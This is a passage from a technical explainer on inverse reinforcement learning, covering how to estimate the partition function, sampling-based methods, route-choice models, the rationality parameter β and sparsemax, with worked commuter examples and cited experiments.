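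A posterior can also help decide which demonstration to request next. In the grids, Bajgar and colleagues let the program choose the starting point of each new demonstration to learn as much as possible about the reward. QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk over 30 requests, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10. In a simulated moon landing, where ValueWalk was not available for comparison, choosing starting points this way worked much better than choosing them at random.

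## Sampling worse trajectories when they cannot all be counted

The backward pass finds Z by visiting every place on the map, so it requires a list of places and of where each action leads. Ziebart and colleagues could provide both for the roads around Pittsburgh, but this is impractical for a robot arm. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) taught a robot to put a plate in a dish rack, describing its state with 32 numbers, such as joint angles and velocities. Dividing each number into only ten ranges would give 10³² states. They also couldn't predict where an action would lead, because that depends on how the plate and the rack touch.

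In a continuous task like this, Z is an integral over infinitely many trajectories. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) notes that the computation needed to find Z exactly grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Most researchers therefore estimate Z from a sample of trajectories, and the estimate is inaccurate if the sample contains only good ones.

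### Estimating Z from a sample

Let q be any procedure that produces trajectories at random, with a known probability q(τ) of producing trajectory τ. After drawing M trajectories from q, we can estimate Z as

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

This method is called *importance sampling*. If q produces one trajectory twice as often as another, dividing by q(τ) makes each sample of the first count half as much. The estimate's average is the sum of q(τ) × exp(R(τ))/q(τ) over all trajectories. The q's cancel and leave Z, provided that q gives every trajectory a positive probability.

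The observer can use the same draws to estimate the expected feature counts needed to update the reward. The observer multiplies each drawn trajectory's counts by a weight of exp(R(τ))/q(τ), adds up the results and divides by the total weight. Suppose that each minute lowers the commuter's reward by one point and q picks each route with probability 1/3. If 30 draws contain A 8 times, B 12 times and C 10 times, the weighted average is 10.38 minutes, compared with the exact figure of 10.29.

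The accuracy of the estimate depends on the choice of q:

| Probability that q produces A, B, C | Standard error of Z after 100 draws |
|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 9% |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 33% |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 26% |
| 72.7%, 26.8%, 0.5% | 0% |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, but always 27% too low |

With the probabilities in the fourth row, a single draw gives Z exactly, because exp(R)/q is the same for every route. The ideal q is proportional to exp(R), as Finn and colleagues point out, but that is the distribution we were trying to compute.

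The last row is what an ordinary route planner would produce, since a planner returns only the best route. All 100 draws agree, so nothing looks wrong, but the estimate of Z is e⁻¹⁰, or 0.0000454, when the true value is 0.0000624. Dividing by this estimate gives route A a probability of 1, route B 0.37 and route C 0.007, which add up to 1.37 instead of 1.

An observer who fits the reward with this sample wrongly concludes that the driver prefers longer trips. If each minute lowers the reward by w points, the estimated log Z is −10w, and the average log-likelihood of the driver's trips is −10.5w + 10w = −0.5w. The driver's trips average half a minute longer than the only route in the sample, so this value rises without limit as w falls, even after w becomes negative and extra minutes raise the reward. Each update lowers w further and makes the observer surer of the wrong conclusion. Finn and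 colleagues found that the same thing happened frequently in practice when they used small batches of samples without adding demonstrations.

### A shortcut that nobody takes

Suppose the commuter could also reach work in six minutes by driving across a pedestrian square, but nobody does this. The observer adds a second weight to the reward function, for crossing the square, and starts it at zero.

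If the sample contains only A, B and C, the square appears in neither the demonstrations nor the sample. The difference between its observed and expected counts is zero, so its weight never changes. The fitted penalty is still 0.60 per minute, which gives the route across the square a return of −3.6, compared with −6.0 for route A. When the observer uses this reward to forecast behaviour on the full map, it predicts that 87% of trips will cross the square. An assistant looking for the best route would recommend crossing the square every day.

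Because a neural network has no separate weight that stays at zero, it extrapolates the square's reward from ordinary roads, and that reward could be anything.

If trajectories sampled from q sometimes cross the square, the expected count exceeds the observed count of zero, and the updates lower the weight. Without a penalty on large weights, they keep lowering it indefinitely. The sample therefore has to include trajectories that score highly under the current reward but that people avoid. Small variations on the demonstrated routes may not be enough.

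An observer who knows that cars may not cross the square can leave those trajectories out of Z. *X-MEN* (Ding and Xue, 2022) does this for rules that apply to a whole trajectory, such as spending at least half the journey in a certain area. These rules are difficult for the backward pass because whether a move is allowed can depend on everything that came before it. Its sampler repeatedly removes a random half of the permitted trajectories until one remains, and it guarantees that average feature counts from the sample are within a fixed factor of the correct values. In the paper's tests, every trajectory from X-MEN followed the rules, while at least 60% of those from the other methods broke them. Existing methods for learning under constraints could handle only rules about single states, so the comparison mostly shows that building a known rule into the sampler helps.

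### Sampling from a fixed policy

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample from a policy that stays the same while the reward changes. They begin with a distribution Q, which describes how someone would behave under some baseline policy. They then look for the distribution P with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q, among those whose feature counts match the expert's to within a tolerance. Lagrange multipliers give

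P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

The tolerance penalizes large weights and shrinks with more demonstrations. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) shows that this model is the maximum entropy model if the baseline policy is uniform and all trajectories have the same length.

The observer doesn't need to know the probabilities of chance events in the world. These are the same under the model and the sampling policy, so they cancel when we divide a trajectory's probability under one by its probability under the other. Only the action probabilities remain, and the observer chose those. The observer only needs to run the sampling policy on the real system and record the results.

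However, P handles chance events in the same way as Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 formula, so it still gives too much probability to gambles such as the drawbridge. Snoswell and colleagues derive that formula rigorously, as the distribution closest to the natural course of events among those that match the observed feature counts, but its predictions are the same.

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 2,500 squares, where each move succeeded 70% of the time, using ten demonstrations by a simulated expert. A version of maximum entropy IRL that first had to learn where actions lead failed to find the reward at the goal, and its policies earned nothing on average. The relative entropy method found a reward similar to the expert's with only ten random trajectories in its sample. On a simulated racetrack, both methods came close to the expert's reward. In both tests, the researchers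 used the true transition probabilities to turn each learned reward into a policy, so the results measure the quality of the learned rewards, not the performance of a complete robot.

A rough estimate of Z was evidently good enough on that grid, but random sampling can become very inefficient in longer tasks. Suppose a journey has 20 junctions, each offering two roads, one of which takes a minute longer. If each minute lowers the reward by one point, an observer who picks roads at random must sample about 4,700 journeys to estimate Z with a standard error of 10%. With 100 junctions, the number rises to about 25 billion. Nearly all random journeys include many more slow roads than the journeys that are likely under the model, so the estimate depends mostly on the few good ones.

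### Improving the sampler along with the reward

Finn and colleagues let the sampling policy follow the reward. Their method, guided cost learning, works as follows:

1. Start with a random controller, or with one that roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Run the controller on the robot and record what happens.
3. Add the new recordings to all the earlier ones, and use the whole collection to estimate Z and update the reward.
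4. Adjust the controller slightly, so that it earns more of the new reward but still behaves somewhat randomly.
5. Return to step 2.

The controller can be useful long before it is optimal, because its samples only need to come from roughly the right region. By then the samples come from several controllers, so the estimate divides each sample's term by the average probability those controllers give it.

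In step 3, Finn and colleagues also add demonstrations to the sample. In the commuter example, suppose half the sample comes from a planner that always takes A and half from the driver's record. The combined q is then 85% A, 12.5% B and 2.5% C. Because q now includes every route the driver took, the estimate of Z is right on average and the cost of a minute no longer diverges to minus infinity. To use this q, the observer has to know how probable each demonstration was. Finn and colleagues approximate this by fitting a normal distribution to the demonstrations.

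Adding demonstrations does not bring the pedestrian square into the sample, because no demonstration crosses it. But if the current reward rates the square highly, the improving controller will learn to drive across it. The square will then appear in the sample, and the next update will lower its weight.

The randomness in step 4 also matters. In a test with known answers, Finn and colleagues generated 40 demonstrations of a simple moving object and compared the learned distribution of trajectories with the true one. The full method came close to the average and spread of the demonstrations. When they stopped rewarding randomness, the average was about right but the spread fell to zero, much like that of a planner that takes A every day. When they stopped dividing by q, the average was still about right but the spread was much too large. Estimating the demonstrations' probabilities, instead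 of using the true ones, made the results only slightly worse.

They then tried two tasks on a real robot, a PR2. People guided its arm by hand 20 to 30 times for each task. In one task, the robot had to put a plate in the correct slot of a rack without breaking it. In the other, it had to pour 15 almonds from one cup into another, using a camera to find the second cup. The table shows how often the plate went in safely and what share of the almonds reached the cup.

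| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, with its own controller | Guided cost learning, with a new controller trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Both methods represented the reward with neural networks, and relative entropy IRL had slightly more samples, so the difference probably comes from which trajectories were sampled. Simulations support this. The methods with fixed samplers generally didn't improve when Finn and colleagues gave them more samples, because the extra samples came from the same distribution as the old ones.

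The controller that had learned alongside the reward poured well, but a new controller trained on the finished reward for a different cup position succeeded only 34% of the time. This is the most important result for anyone who wants to know what the demonstrator was trying to do. Finn and colleagues say that rewards learned for complex movements tend to explain the demonstrations "only locally", and suggest that one can keep the controller and discard the reward. That is sensible if the aim is only to pour almonds into a cup, but it leaves the observer without a reward that transfers.

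The learned reward also depends partly on assumptions about the task. Finn and colleagues penalise rewards that change abruptly along a trajectory and encourage rewards that rise steadily as a demonstration proceeds. When they removed the first rule in simulation, the robot failed to insert a peg into a hole. Both rules seem reasonable for movements that end at a target, but a person who takes a long detour for a good reason would break the second.

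An observer who knows exactly where actions lead can improve the samples directly, without training a controller. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) uses Langevin sampling, which starts from some sequence of actions and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that raises the return, adding a little random noise each time. The noise keeps the sequence from settling on the best trajectory. With small enough steps and enough time, the method samples trajectories roughly in proportion to the exponential of their return. The paper applies this to simulated driving with one car and several.

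### A classifier instead of an estimate of Z

*Adversarial IRL* replaces the estimate of Z with a program that tries to tell demonstrations from samples. For each trajectory, this classifier announces the probability that it is a demonstration:

D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + q(τ))

where q(τ) is the known probability that the sampler produces τ, and f is a function that the classifier learns. Suppose that the classifier sees equal numbers of the driver's trips and sampled trips, and the sampler currently takes A half the time:

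| Route | Driver | Sampler | Best possible D | Resulting f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 58% | −0.36 |
| B | 25% | 30% | 45% | −1.39 |
| C | 5% | 20% | 20% | −3.00 |

For route A, the best answer is 70/(70 + 50), or 58%. The only f that produces this answer is the logarithm of 0.70, the driver's probability of taking A. The exponentials of the three values of f add up to one without a separate calculation of Z, because f already includes it. The value of f for A is higher than the other two by 1.03 and 2.64, the same gaps we inferred from the trip counts earlier.

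The sampler then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log q. The reward is positive for A and negative for B and C, so the sampler takes A more often. When the sampler matches the driver, D is 1/2 for every route and training stops.

The sampler still has to produce some worse trajectories. If it never took route C, q would be zero there and D would be 1 whatever the value of f, so the classifier could not learn how much the driver dislikes C. The classifier also learns nothing about the pedestrian square until the sampler tries it.

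In 2016, Finn and three colleagues proposed this scheme for whole trajectories but didn't test it. Fu, Luo and Levine tested it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and it worked poorly on all but the simplest task. A classifier given whole trajectories can easily memorise the demonstrations, and then its outputs don't help the sampler improve. Fu and colleagues therefore classify single steps, using the probability of one action in one state.

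This made training work but created a new difficulty. At the end of training, f is the logarithm of the expert's policy, so it copes with changed roads no better than a copied policy does. To separate the reward from the policy, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the part of f that reflects where actions lead. The reward g depends only on the current state, so it cannot favour particular turns. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if each action in a given state always has the same result, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

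They tested transfer with a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. After learning a reward from its movements, they shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained it again. The ant scored 315.5 with the true reward and 130.3 with the learned state-only reward, by turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs in the latter case. The whole-trajectory method scored about −44. GAIL, an imitation method that also trains a classifier but learns no reward, scored −58.8 with the policy it had copied from the healthy ant. The learned state-only reward therefore still worked after the change, although the ant scored less than half as much as it did with the true reward.

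When the environment stays the same, the method performs worse if the reward can depend only on the state. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, it scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward, slightly above the expert's 1,811.2, but only 891.9 with a state-only reward. The experts in all these tests were programs trained on the true reward, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method handles human mistakes.

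### Comparing a demonstration with its neighbours

Levine and Koltun avoid sampling altogether by using the *Laplace approximation*, which treats the distribution as a normal distribution around the demonstration. Suppose for simplicity that the person chooses a single number u, such as a speed. Let g be the slope of the return at the chosen value and H its curvature, which is negative near a peak. Replacing the return with a parabola of the same slope and curvature turns Z into an integral with a known answer, and the probability density of the choice becomes

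P(u) ≈ √(−H / 2π) × exp(g² / 2H)

With many actions, g becomes a list of slopes and H a table of curvatures, but the formula keeps the same form.

The exponential term is largest when the slope is zero, so the formula gives higher values to rewards that peak close to what the person did. The square root is larger for steeper peaks, which rules out the degenerate reward of zero, since that reward is flat everywhere and gives every choice a density of zero.

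Suppose a driver's speeds on an empty road average 60 miles per hour, with a standard deviation of 4. If the return is −½k(speed − best speed)², the likelihood is highest when the best speed is 60 and k = 1/16. Driving 4 miles per hour too fast or too slow then lowers the return by half a point. The approximation is exact here because the return is a parabola.

Levine and Koltun consider it an advantage that their method compares a trajectory only with nearby alternatives. Suppose a skilled driver takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. An observer who compares that journey with every other journey has to explain the poor route as well, whereas their method compares it only with slightly different ways of driving the same roads. The method can therefore learn from the driver's cornering without assuming anything about the choice of route. However, it also learns nothing from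 that choice, so the commuter's 25 trips on B would not count as evidence about how A compares with B.

The method needs a smooth return and a known, predictable effect for every action. It also fails if a demonstration lies in a valley of the return, where the curvature has the wrong sign. To avoid this, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that makes every demonstration look like a peak, then gradually reduce its weight to zero.

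### What goes wrong without Z

When an observer compares several possible goals, leaving out Z favours the easy ones. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) studies programs that must infer a goal from a single demonstration. Suppose a park has ten paths. Eight pass the lake, and one of those eight also passes a statue. A walker takes the path that passes both. The observer thinks the walker wanted to see either the lake or the statue, with equal probability, and that seeing it was worth two points.

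The return is two points under either theory, so an observer who looks only at returns can't choose between them. But Z is 8e² + 2 = 61.1 for the lake and e² + 9 = 16.4 for the statue. Dividing by Z makes the statue the more likely goal, with a probability of 79%, because most walkers would pass the lake anyway and so passing it is weak evidence of wanting to.

Wantlin and colleagues prove that one existing approach, which matches the states a demonstrator visits but ignores Z, systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator is doing. Estimating Z for every possible goal would be difficult, so they train a program to generate its own goals, practise reaching them and infer goals from trajectories. Given a new demonstration, the program then estimates the goal directly. They report that this works better than earlier methods on simulated control tasks, including some whose rewards don't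 correspond to a single goal. A person who trades time against a river view is harder to describe with a single goal.

### Scoring human driving against a list of candidates

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential model to real drivers on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. They doubted that human driving is always locally optimal, which the Laplace approximation requires, so they approximated Z with a short list of alternative trajectories.

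For each five-second stretch of driving, they generated about 30 candidate trajectories. In each one, the car stays in its lane or moves one lane left or right, and ends at a speed up to 5 metres per second above or below its current speed. They simulated each candidate among the surrounding traffic and measured features such as speed, comfort, distance to other cars and how hard other drivers had to brake. The sum for Z covers only these candidates and doesn't divide by q, so the choice of candidates determines which alternatives count and how heavily.

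They chose 100 cars and divided each car's journey into 50 stretches, using 35 to learn the driver's reward and 15 to test it. The error is the distance between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the nearest of the model's three most probable candidates.

| Model | Average error in metres |
|---|---|
| A separate reward for each driver | 2.07 |
| One reward for all drivers | 2.68 |
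| Standard traffic rules for following and changing lanes | 4.50 |
| Constant speed | 4.99 |

The comparison favours the learned rewards, because they make three predictions and the last two models make only one. The comparison between the first two rows is fair, and it suggests that drivers on the same road at the same time of day want noticeably different things.

A second experiment shows how unrealistic alternatives distort a reward. In the main version, simulated drivers slow down when a candidate trajectory puts a car in front of them. Huang and colleagues repeated the fitting with traffic that never reacts, so many lane changes appeared to end in a crash or a near miss. Those candidates contributed almost nothing to Z, even though real drivers could have chosen them safely. With one reward for all drivers, the error on new data rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres, but the error on the training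 data fell slightly, from 2.23 to 2.16, so choosing a sample by training error alone would have favoured the worse one.

Some candidate trajectories end in a collision, but the human drivers practically never crash, so learning the collision weight from the data would push it ever lower. Huang and colleagues fixed the weight at −10, which they found more accurate than learning it.

They acknowledge that their candidates may not cover every possible manoeuvre. They also caution that they designed the learned reward to score these candidates, and that it may not work as an ordinary reward function for training a driving program. Such a program could find trajectories that were not among the candidates.

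## How alternatives compete and how fast probability falls

The highway study compared each stretch of driving with about 30 candidate trajectories, and a different list would have produced a different inferred reward. The exponential formula doesn't specify which trajectories to include, how to count them, or what value β should take.

### Whole routes or single turns

The taxi model divides probability among complete routes, while the original form of Bayesian IRL divides it among the actions available at each step, in proportion to exp(βQ*). Here Q* is the value of an action if the person makes no mistakes afterwards.

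Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good paths between two places. Paths 1 and 2 start on the same road and then split, while path 3 shares no road with the others. If complete paths compete, each has a probability of one third. If single turns compete, the driver first chooses between two equally good roads, so path 3 gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. When turns compete, the probabilities can also change on the return trip. If all three paths begin on separate roads at the far end, each gets one third.

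They identify this as *label bias*, a problem already familiar from models that label sequences of data. A path competes only with the alternatives at the junctions it passes, and never with paths that branched off earlier. Paths with few branches therefore get extra probability, and the best path may not be the most probable. Suppose that turning left leads to a single route of 10.5 minutes, and turning right leads to a fork with two routes of 10 minutes each. With β = 1 and a reward of −1 per minute, the probabilities are:

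| Route | Minutes | Complete routes compete | Single turns compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10.5 | 23.3% | 37.8% |
| Right, first branch | 10 | 38.4% | 31.1% |
| Right, second branch | 10 | 38.4% | 31.1% |

The whole-route model can also be written as a rule for choosing each turn, using the soft values from earlier. Levine's soft value includes every continuation after a turn, not only the best one as Q* does. In the three-path example, including both paths that use the shared road adds log 2, or 0.69, to the road's value and raises its probability from one half to two thirds.

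For the original commuter, the choice of model barely affects the probabilities, because route C adds little to the value of the fork. The single-turn model gives the three routes 73.1%, 26.4% and 0.5%, and the whole-route model gives them 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5%.

It matters more when the observer infers returns from the trips. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that probabilities based on Q* determine how much each action loses compared with the best one. If B and C share a first road, the driver's 70 trips on A and 30 towards the fork imply that B's return is 0.85 below A's, in units of 1/β, because this model values the fork at the return of its better route, B. The whole-route model gives a gap of 1.03 from the same trips. The gap between A and C is 2.46 in the Q* model and 2.64 in the whole-route model.

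Which version makes more sense depends on why people depart from the best route. If drivers have hidden reasons that change daily, a fork with two good branches is worth more than a single road, because the driver can pick whichever branch suits that day. If they make mistakes instead, a second branch no better than the first gives them no reason to choose the fork. The whole-route model's better fit in the taxi study suggests that label bias matters on real roads.

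### When two routes are almost the same

Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider almost the same three paths and prefer the opposite answer. Suppose paths 1 and 2 are identical until the last few metres. A driver would hardly think of them as two routes, so giving 50% to path 3 and 25% to each of the others is more sensible than giving each path a third.

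Each argument is reasonable for a different amount of overlap. If paths 1 and 2 split just after the start, they are practically separate routes, and a third each seems right. If they split just before the end, they are practically one route. But neither model accounts for how much the paths overlap, so the single-turn model gives 50%, 25% and 25% in both cases, and the whole-route model gives a third each in both.

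The whole-route model also makes the ratio between two routes' probabilities depend only on their returns, regardless of which other routes are on the map. Economists call this *independence from irrelevant alternatives*. It causes a problem when a map lists one route twice. Suppose route B passes a traffic island, and the map records passing it on the left and on the right as separate routes of 11 minutes each. With β = 1 and one point per minute, the probability of A falls from 72.7% to 57.4%, and B's two variants get 21.1% each, even though the driver and the roads haven't changed.

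Listing B twice also changes the inferred reward. With the original map, the driver's average of 10.5 minutes implied a penalty of 0.60 points per minute. With B listed twice, the same average implies 0.84. The duplicate raises the predicted number of trips on B for any given penalty, so the observer must infer that the driver dislikes delay more strongly to explain why there were so few.

Large numbers of distinct alternatives can have a similar effect. If one path is best and 1,000 others are each worse by 5 points, the probability of the best path at β = 1 is

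1 / (1 + 1000 × e⁻⁵) = 12.9%

although it is about 148 times as probable as any one rival. The rivals would have to be worse by 6.9 points, the natural logarithm of 1,000, for the best path to reach 50%.

This can be reasonable. A journey with ten junctions and two roads at each has 1,024 routes, and even a careful driver may well go wrong somewhere. The Gumbel shocks described earlier lead to the same conclusion. If each of 1,000 routes has its own independent shock with σ = 1, the largest is typically about 6.9 points higher than a single shock, which is enough to overcome a disadvantage of 5. But the two ways around a traffic island on route B don't have independent shocks, because an accident on that route or a craving for a bakery there affects both equally. Counting every alternative is therefore right only when each is a separate opportunity or a separate chance to make a mistake,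 rather than another description of the same route.

Mai and colleagues let the data decide how much the options beyond a place should count. They give each place s a positive number μ(s) and, for actions with certain results, define its value as

V(s) = μ(s) log Σ exp(Q(s,a) / μ(s))

With μ = 1 everywhere, this is the ordinary whole-route model. As μ approaches zero at the place where paths 1 and 2 split, the value of that place approaches the value of its best branch. The probability of path 3 then approaches 50%, and those of paths 1 and 2 approach 25% each. With μ = ½ there, path 3 has a probability of 41%, and paths 1 and 2 have 29% each.

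They tested the model on 1,832 taxi trips over a network of 7,288 road links, using features such as travel time and left turns for the reward. They let μ depend on the number of roads into and out of each link and on a measure of overlap. After training on 80% of the trips, Mai and colleagues compared the two models on the rest:

| Measure on new trips | Ordinary model | With μ learned |
|---|---|---|
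| Total log probability | −566.4 | −523.4 |
| Average share of each trip predicted | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Trips at least 90% correct | 63.5% | 67.1% |

The new model made a typical trip only about 12% more probable, and overlap may not explain all of that gain. μ also controls how random the driver's choice is at each place, so the model could have improved just by accounting for drivers being more predictable at some junctions than at others.

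### Correcting for similarity

A robot arm can move along a continuum of paths, so it has no clear list of routes on which to look for duplicates. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, divide each trajectory's exponentiated return by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

The sum runs over all trajectories τ′, including τ itself, and s is a similarity score that is highest when two trajectories have the same features. Bobu and colleagues use a bell-shaped curve for s and fit its width to a sample of trajectories. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

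In the traffic island example, the similarity s is 1 for identical routes and 0 for clearly different ones. Each variant of B then has a total similarity of 2, so it counts half as much as before, and A's probability returns to 72.7%. If s between the two variants is only 0.5, each has a total of 1.5 and A's probability is 66.8%.

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea by asking 80 people recruited online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group chose between two equally short paths, one on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% chose left. The other group saw the same options plus two more paths on the right that were just as short. Both groups also saw a longer path through the obstacle as a test of attention, and the researchers excluded three people who failed it.

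Based on the first group's choices, the share going left should drop to 23% if each path counts separately, or stay at 47.5% if the three right-hand paths count as one option. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the exponential model's forecast but not from the LESS forecast.

The result is good evidence against counting every path separately in this setting. It is weaker evidence for the LESS formula, because only 37 people saw the extra paths and the true share could plausibly be from about 26% to 56%. Bobu and colleagues also assumed a crowding of one on the left and three on the right, so the experiment didn't test the similarity curve. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand paths.

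Crowding also affects how much an observer learns from a demonstration. If a person's path resembles many other good paths, the exponential model gives it a low probability even under the correct reward, and the observer learns too little from it. The observer learns too much from a path with few neighbours. In simulations with eight different rewards and 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each demonstrator model, the observer inferred the reward better by using the same model as the demonstrator, whether that was LESS or the exponential model. Which model is better therefore depends on how people behave, which the small grid study can't determine on its own.

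Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm that was carrying a coffee mug. They inferred each person's reward ten times, using a different random sample of alternative trajectories each time, and checked whether the answers agreed. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but not with 300 or 1,000. When they combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the exponential model was the more consistent one at the smallest sample size. (Consistent answers can still be wrong, and nobody knew these people's true rewards.)

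The correction depends on the features used to measure similarity. If minutes are the only feature, an 11-minute route on the far side of town looks like a duplicate of B. An observer can compare the paths themselves instead of their features, but still has to decide how close two paths must be to count as the same choice.

### What β means when the reward is unknown

We can infer only the product of β and the reward from the commuter's trips, so we can't distinguish a careful driver who hardly minds delay from a careless one who hates it. Skalse and colleagues prove that the complete policy determines the reward's scale only if β is known.

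A wrong β doesn't matter for some purposes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the ranking of policies. Doubling the assumed β halves the inferred reward, so an observer who knows the complete policy and has everything right except β will still rank all policies correctly.

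The scale matters when the observer compares how strongly two people feel or combines several kinds of evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback. But steering a robot through a maze is harder than saying which of two paths is better, so the observer may need a low β for a person's demonstrations and a high β for the same person's comparisons.

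Their method estimates β from a separate task in which the observer already knows the reward. The person tries to achieve a stated goal, and the observer chooses the β that makes the person's choices most probable. Suppose we ask the commuter to play a driving game that deducts one point per minute, and the commuter again chooses the three routes 70, 25 and 5 times. Because we know the reward, the earlier calculation gives β = 0.60. We could then use this value to interpret trips whose purpose we don't know.

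This works only if the person adopts the stated goal and makes mistakes at the same rate in both tasks. Ghosal and colleagues describe the first requirement as having to "incept" a reward function into someone's head. They can also estimate a separate β for each demonstrator.

### Overestimating and underestimating β

A wrong β does more harm if the candidate rewards have a fixed scale. Suppose that the observer considers only two theories, both with a cost of one point per minute. Under the delay theory, the driver cares only about time. Under the river theory, the driver also values the view on route C at six points, so C has a return of −9 and is the best route. The observer then sees a single trip on C:

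| Assumed β | Probability of C under the delay theory | Probability of C under the river theory | Evidence for the river theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.2% | 36.7% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 66.5% | 136 to 1 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻²² | Almost 100% | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 |

An observer who assumes that the driver almost never errs treats one slip as overwhelming evidence about what the driver wants.

More data won't necessarily correct this. Suppose the delay theory is true and the driver's real β is 0.1, so a typical record of 100 trips has about 40 on A, 36 on B and 24 on C. An observer who assumes β = 1 will favour the river theory by about 4 × 10¹⁵ to one, and each further trip will on average make the error worse. If the driver's real β is instead 1 and the observer assumes 0.1, the observer will correctly favour the delay theory, by about 5 × 10⁷ to one.

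If the observer could also change the cost per minute, neither error would prevent the right conclusion. An observer who wrongly assumed β = 1 for the careless driver would fit a cost of 0.1 points per minute and choose the delay theory. This explains why errors in β can be harmless, as Skalse and Abate's results imply, even though Ghosal and colleagues found harmful ones. Their study used a limited set of possible rewards and only a few choices by each person. A prior or a penalty on large weights also restricts the scale, so many practical methods can have the same problem.

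Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people on grids whose coloured squares had different rewards. The observer first saw five choices under each of four known rewards, used them to estimate β, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more choices. Using the estimated β worked about as well as using the true one, and much better than assuming β = 1 when the choices were very noisy. Underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it, and the researchers recommend erring on the low side.

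They give three theoretical reasons for this. First, a higher assumed β makes the observer more confident. Second, if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the upper bound on the true reward's likelihood falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Third, they argue that if the person never errs, no reward fits better than the true one at any β.

The last claim is too strong because its proof leaves out Z. If the commuter always took A, an observer who assumed β = 1 would find a penalty of two points per minute more likely than the true penalty of one, since the higher penalty gives A a probability of 88% instead of 73%. Route A is best under both penalties, so the mistake is harmless here. The other two arguments are enough to explain why overestimating β is dangerous. But β can also be too low. At β = 0, every reward fits equally well, so the observer learns nothing.

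Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β improved on the default for people who undervalued the future and for people who cared mainly about intense moments. It didn't help with optimists. At some settings of the optimism bias, no combination of a reward and a single β could reproduce their behaviour well. Even where fitting β helped, it often did much worse than a method given the actual bias.

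β also affects which questions an observer should ask. When people were highly rational, demonstrations gave the most information, because each one is a choice from many possible trajectories. When people made many errors, comparisons gave more, since a question with two well-chosen options leaves fewer ways to give an uninformative answer. An observer who assumes that everyone is equally reliable at both may keep asking for demonstrations from someone who can't work the controls.

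In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery. Estimating β from each person's choices under other known rewards led to better inferences from demonstrations than assuming β = 1. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the program could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. The study supports measuring β separately for each kind of feedback, but results from seven people on one grid can't show what values to expect elsewhere.

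### Giving some routes zero probability

However high β is, the exponential model gives every possible route some probability. Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen (2021), in *A perturbed utility route choice model*, consider this neither clearly realistic nor desirable for traffic models, because most of the possible routes through a large network are "quite nonsensical". For example, the model gives some probability to a trip to the shops that passes through every suburb, which a driver wouldn't consider.

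Each absurd option gets very little probability, but there may be many of them. Suppose one action is best at each step and 20 others are each worse by 5 points. At β = 1, the bad actions together get about 12% of the probability. Over ten such steps, the probability of at least one bad action is 72%. *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2018) makes a similar criticism of the exponential rule when there are many actions.

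The exponential model always includes bad options because of the shape of entropy. As an option's probability rises from zero, entropy at first increases infinitely steeply, so giving the option a tiny probability always increases the total of return and entropy. Lee and colleagues replace entropy with a version of *Tsallis entropy*, which for a single choice is

W(p) = ½(1 − Σ p²)

This measure also rewards spreading probability out, but not steeply enough to justify including every option. The resulting rule is called *sparsemax*:

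p(a) = max(score(a) − t, 0)

where the score is the action's value divided by a temperature, and the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to one. If each minute costs the commuter half a point, the scores relative to A are 0, −0.5 and −2.5. The threshold is −0.75, so A gets 0.75, B gets 0.25 and C gets nothing.

| Situation | Exponential | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| Commuter's route A | 59.2% | 75% |
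| Commuter's route B | 35.9% | 25% |
| Commuter's route C | 4.9% | 0% |
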